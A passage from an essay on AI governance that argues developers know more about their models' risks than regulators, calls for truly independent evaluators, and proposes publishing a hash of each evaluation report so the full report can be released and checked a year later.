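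It also leaves the developer knowing more about its own risks than anyone who might restrain it. The developer sees the failed tests, the near misses and the arguments among its staff. Regulators see a summary that it wrote, and the public sees a shorter one. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. An AI company could excuse its silence even more easily, since almost any fact about how well its models do AI research could plausibly count as a trade secret.

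An independent body that reads everything can correct much of this, as long as the developer doesn't choose it, pay it or decide which of its findings to redact. No arrangement in place in late 2026 fully meets that standard, because both companies selected their assessors and kept some power over what the assessors could publish.

Evaluators can also make their secrecy temporary. On the day of a test, the nonprofit could publish a hash of its full report, with a long random number added so that nobody could guess the contents, and promise to release the report after a year. Readers could then use the hash to check that nobody had altered the report. At the recent pace of progress, models a year later would handle tasks about ten times as long, so the old report would be of little use to a competitor. It would also come too late to serve as a warning, but it would show whether the evaluator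 and the developer had been honest when they said a model was safe.
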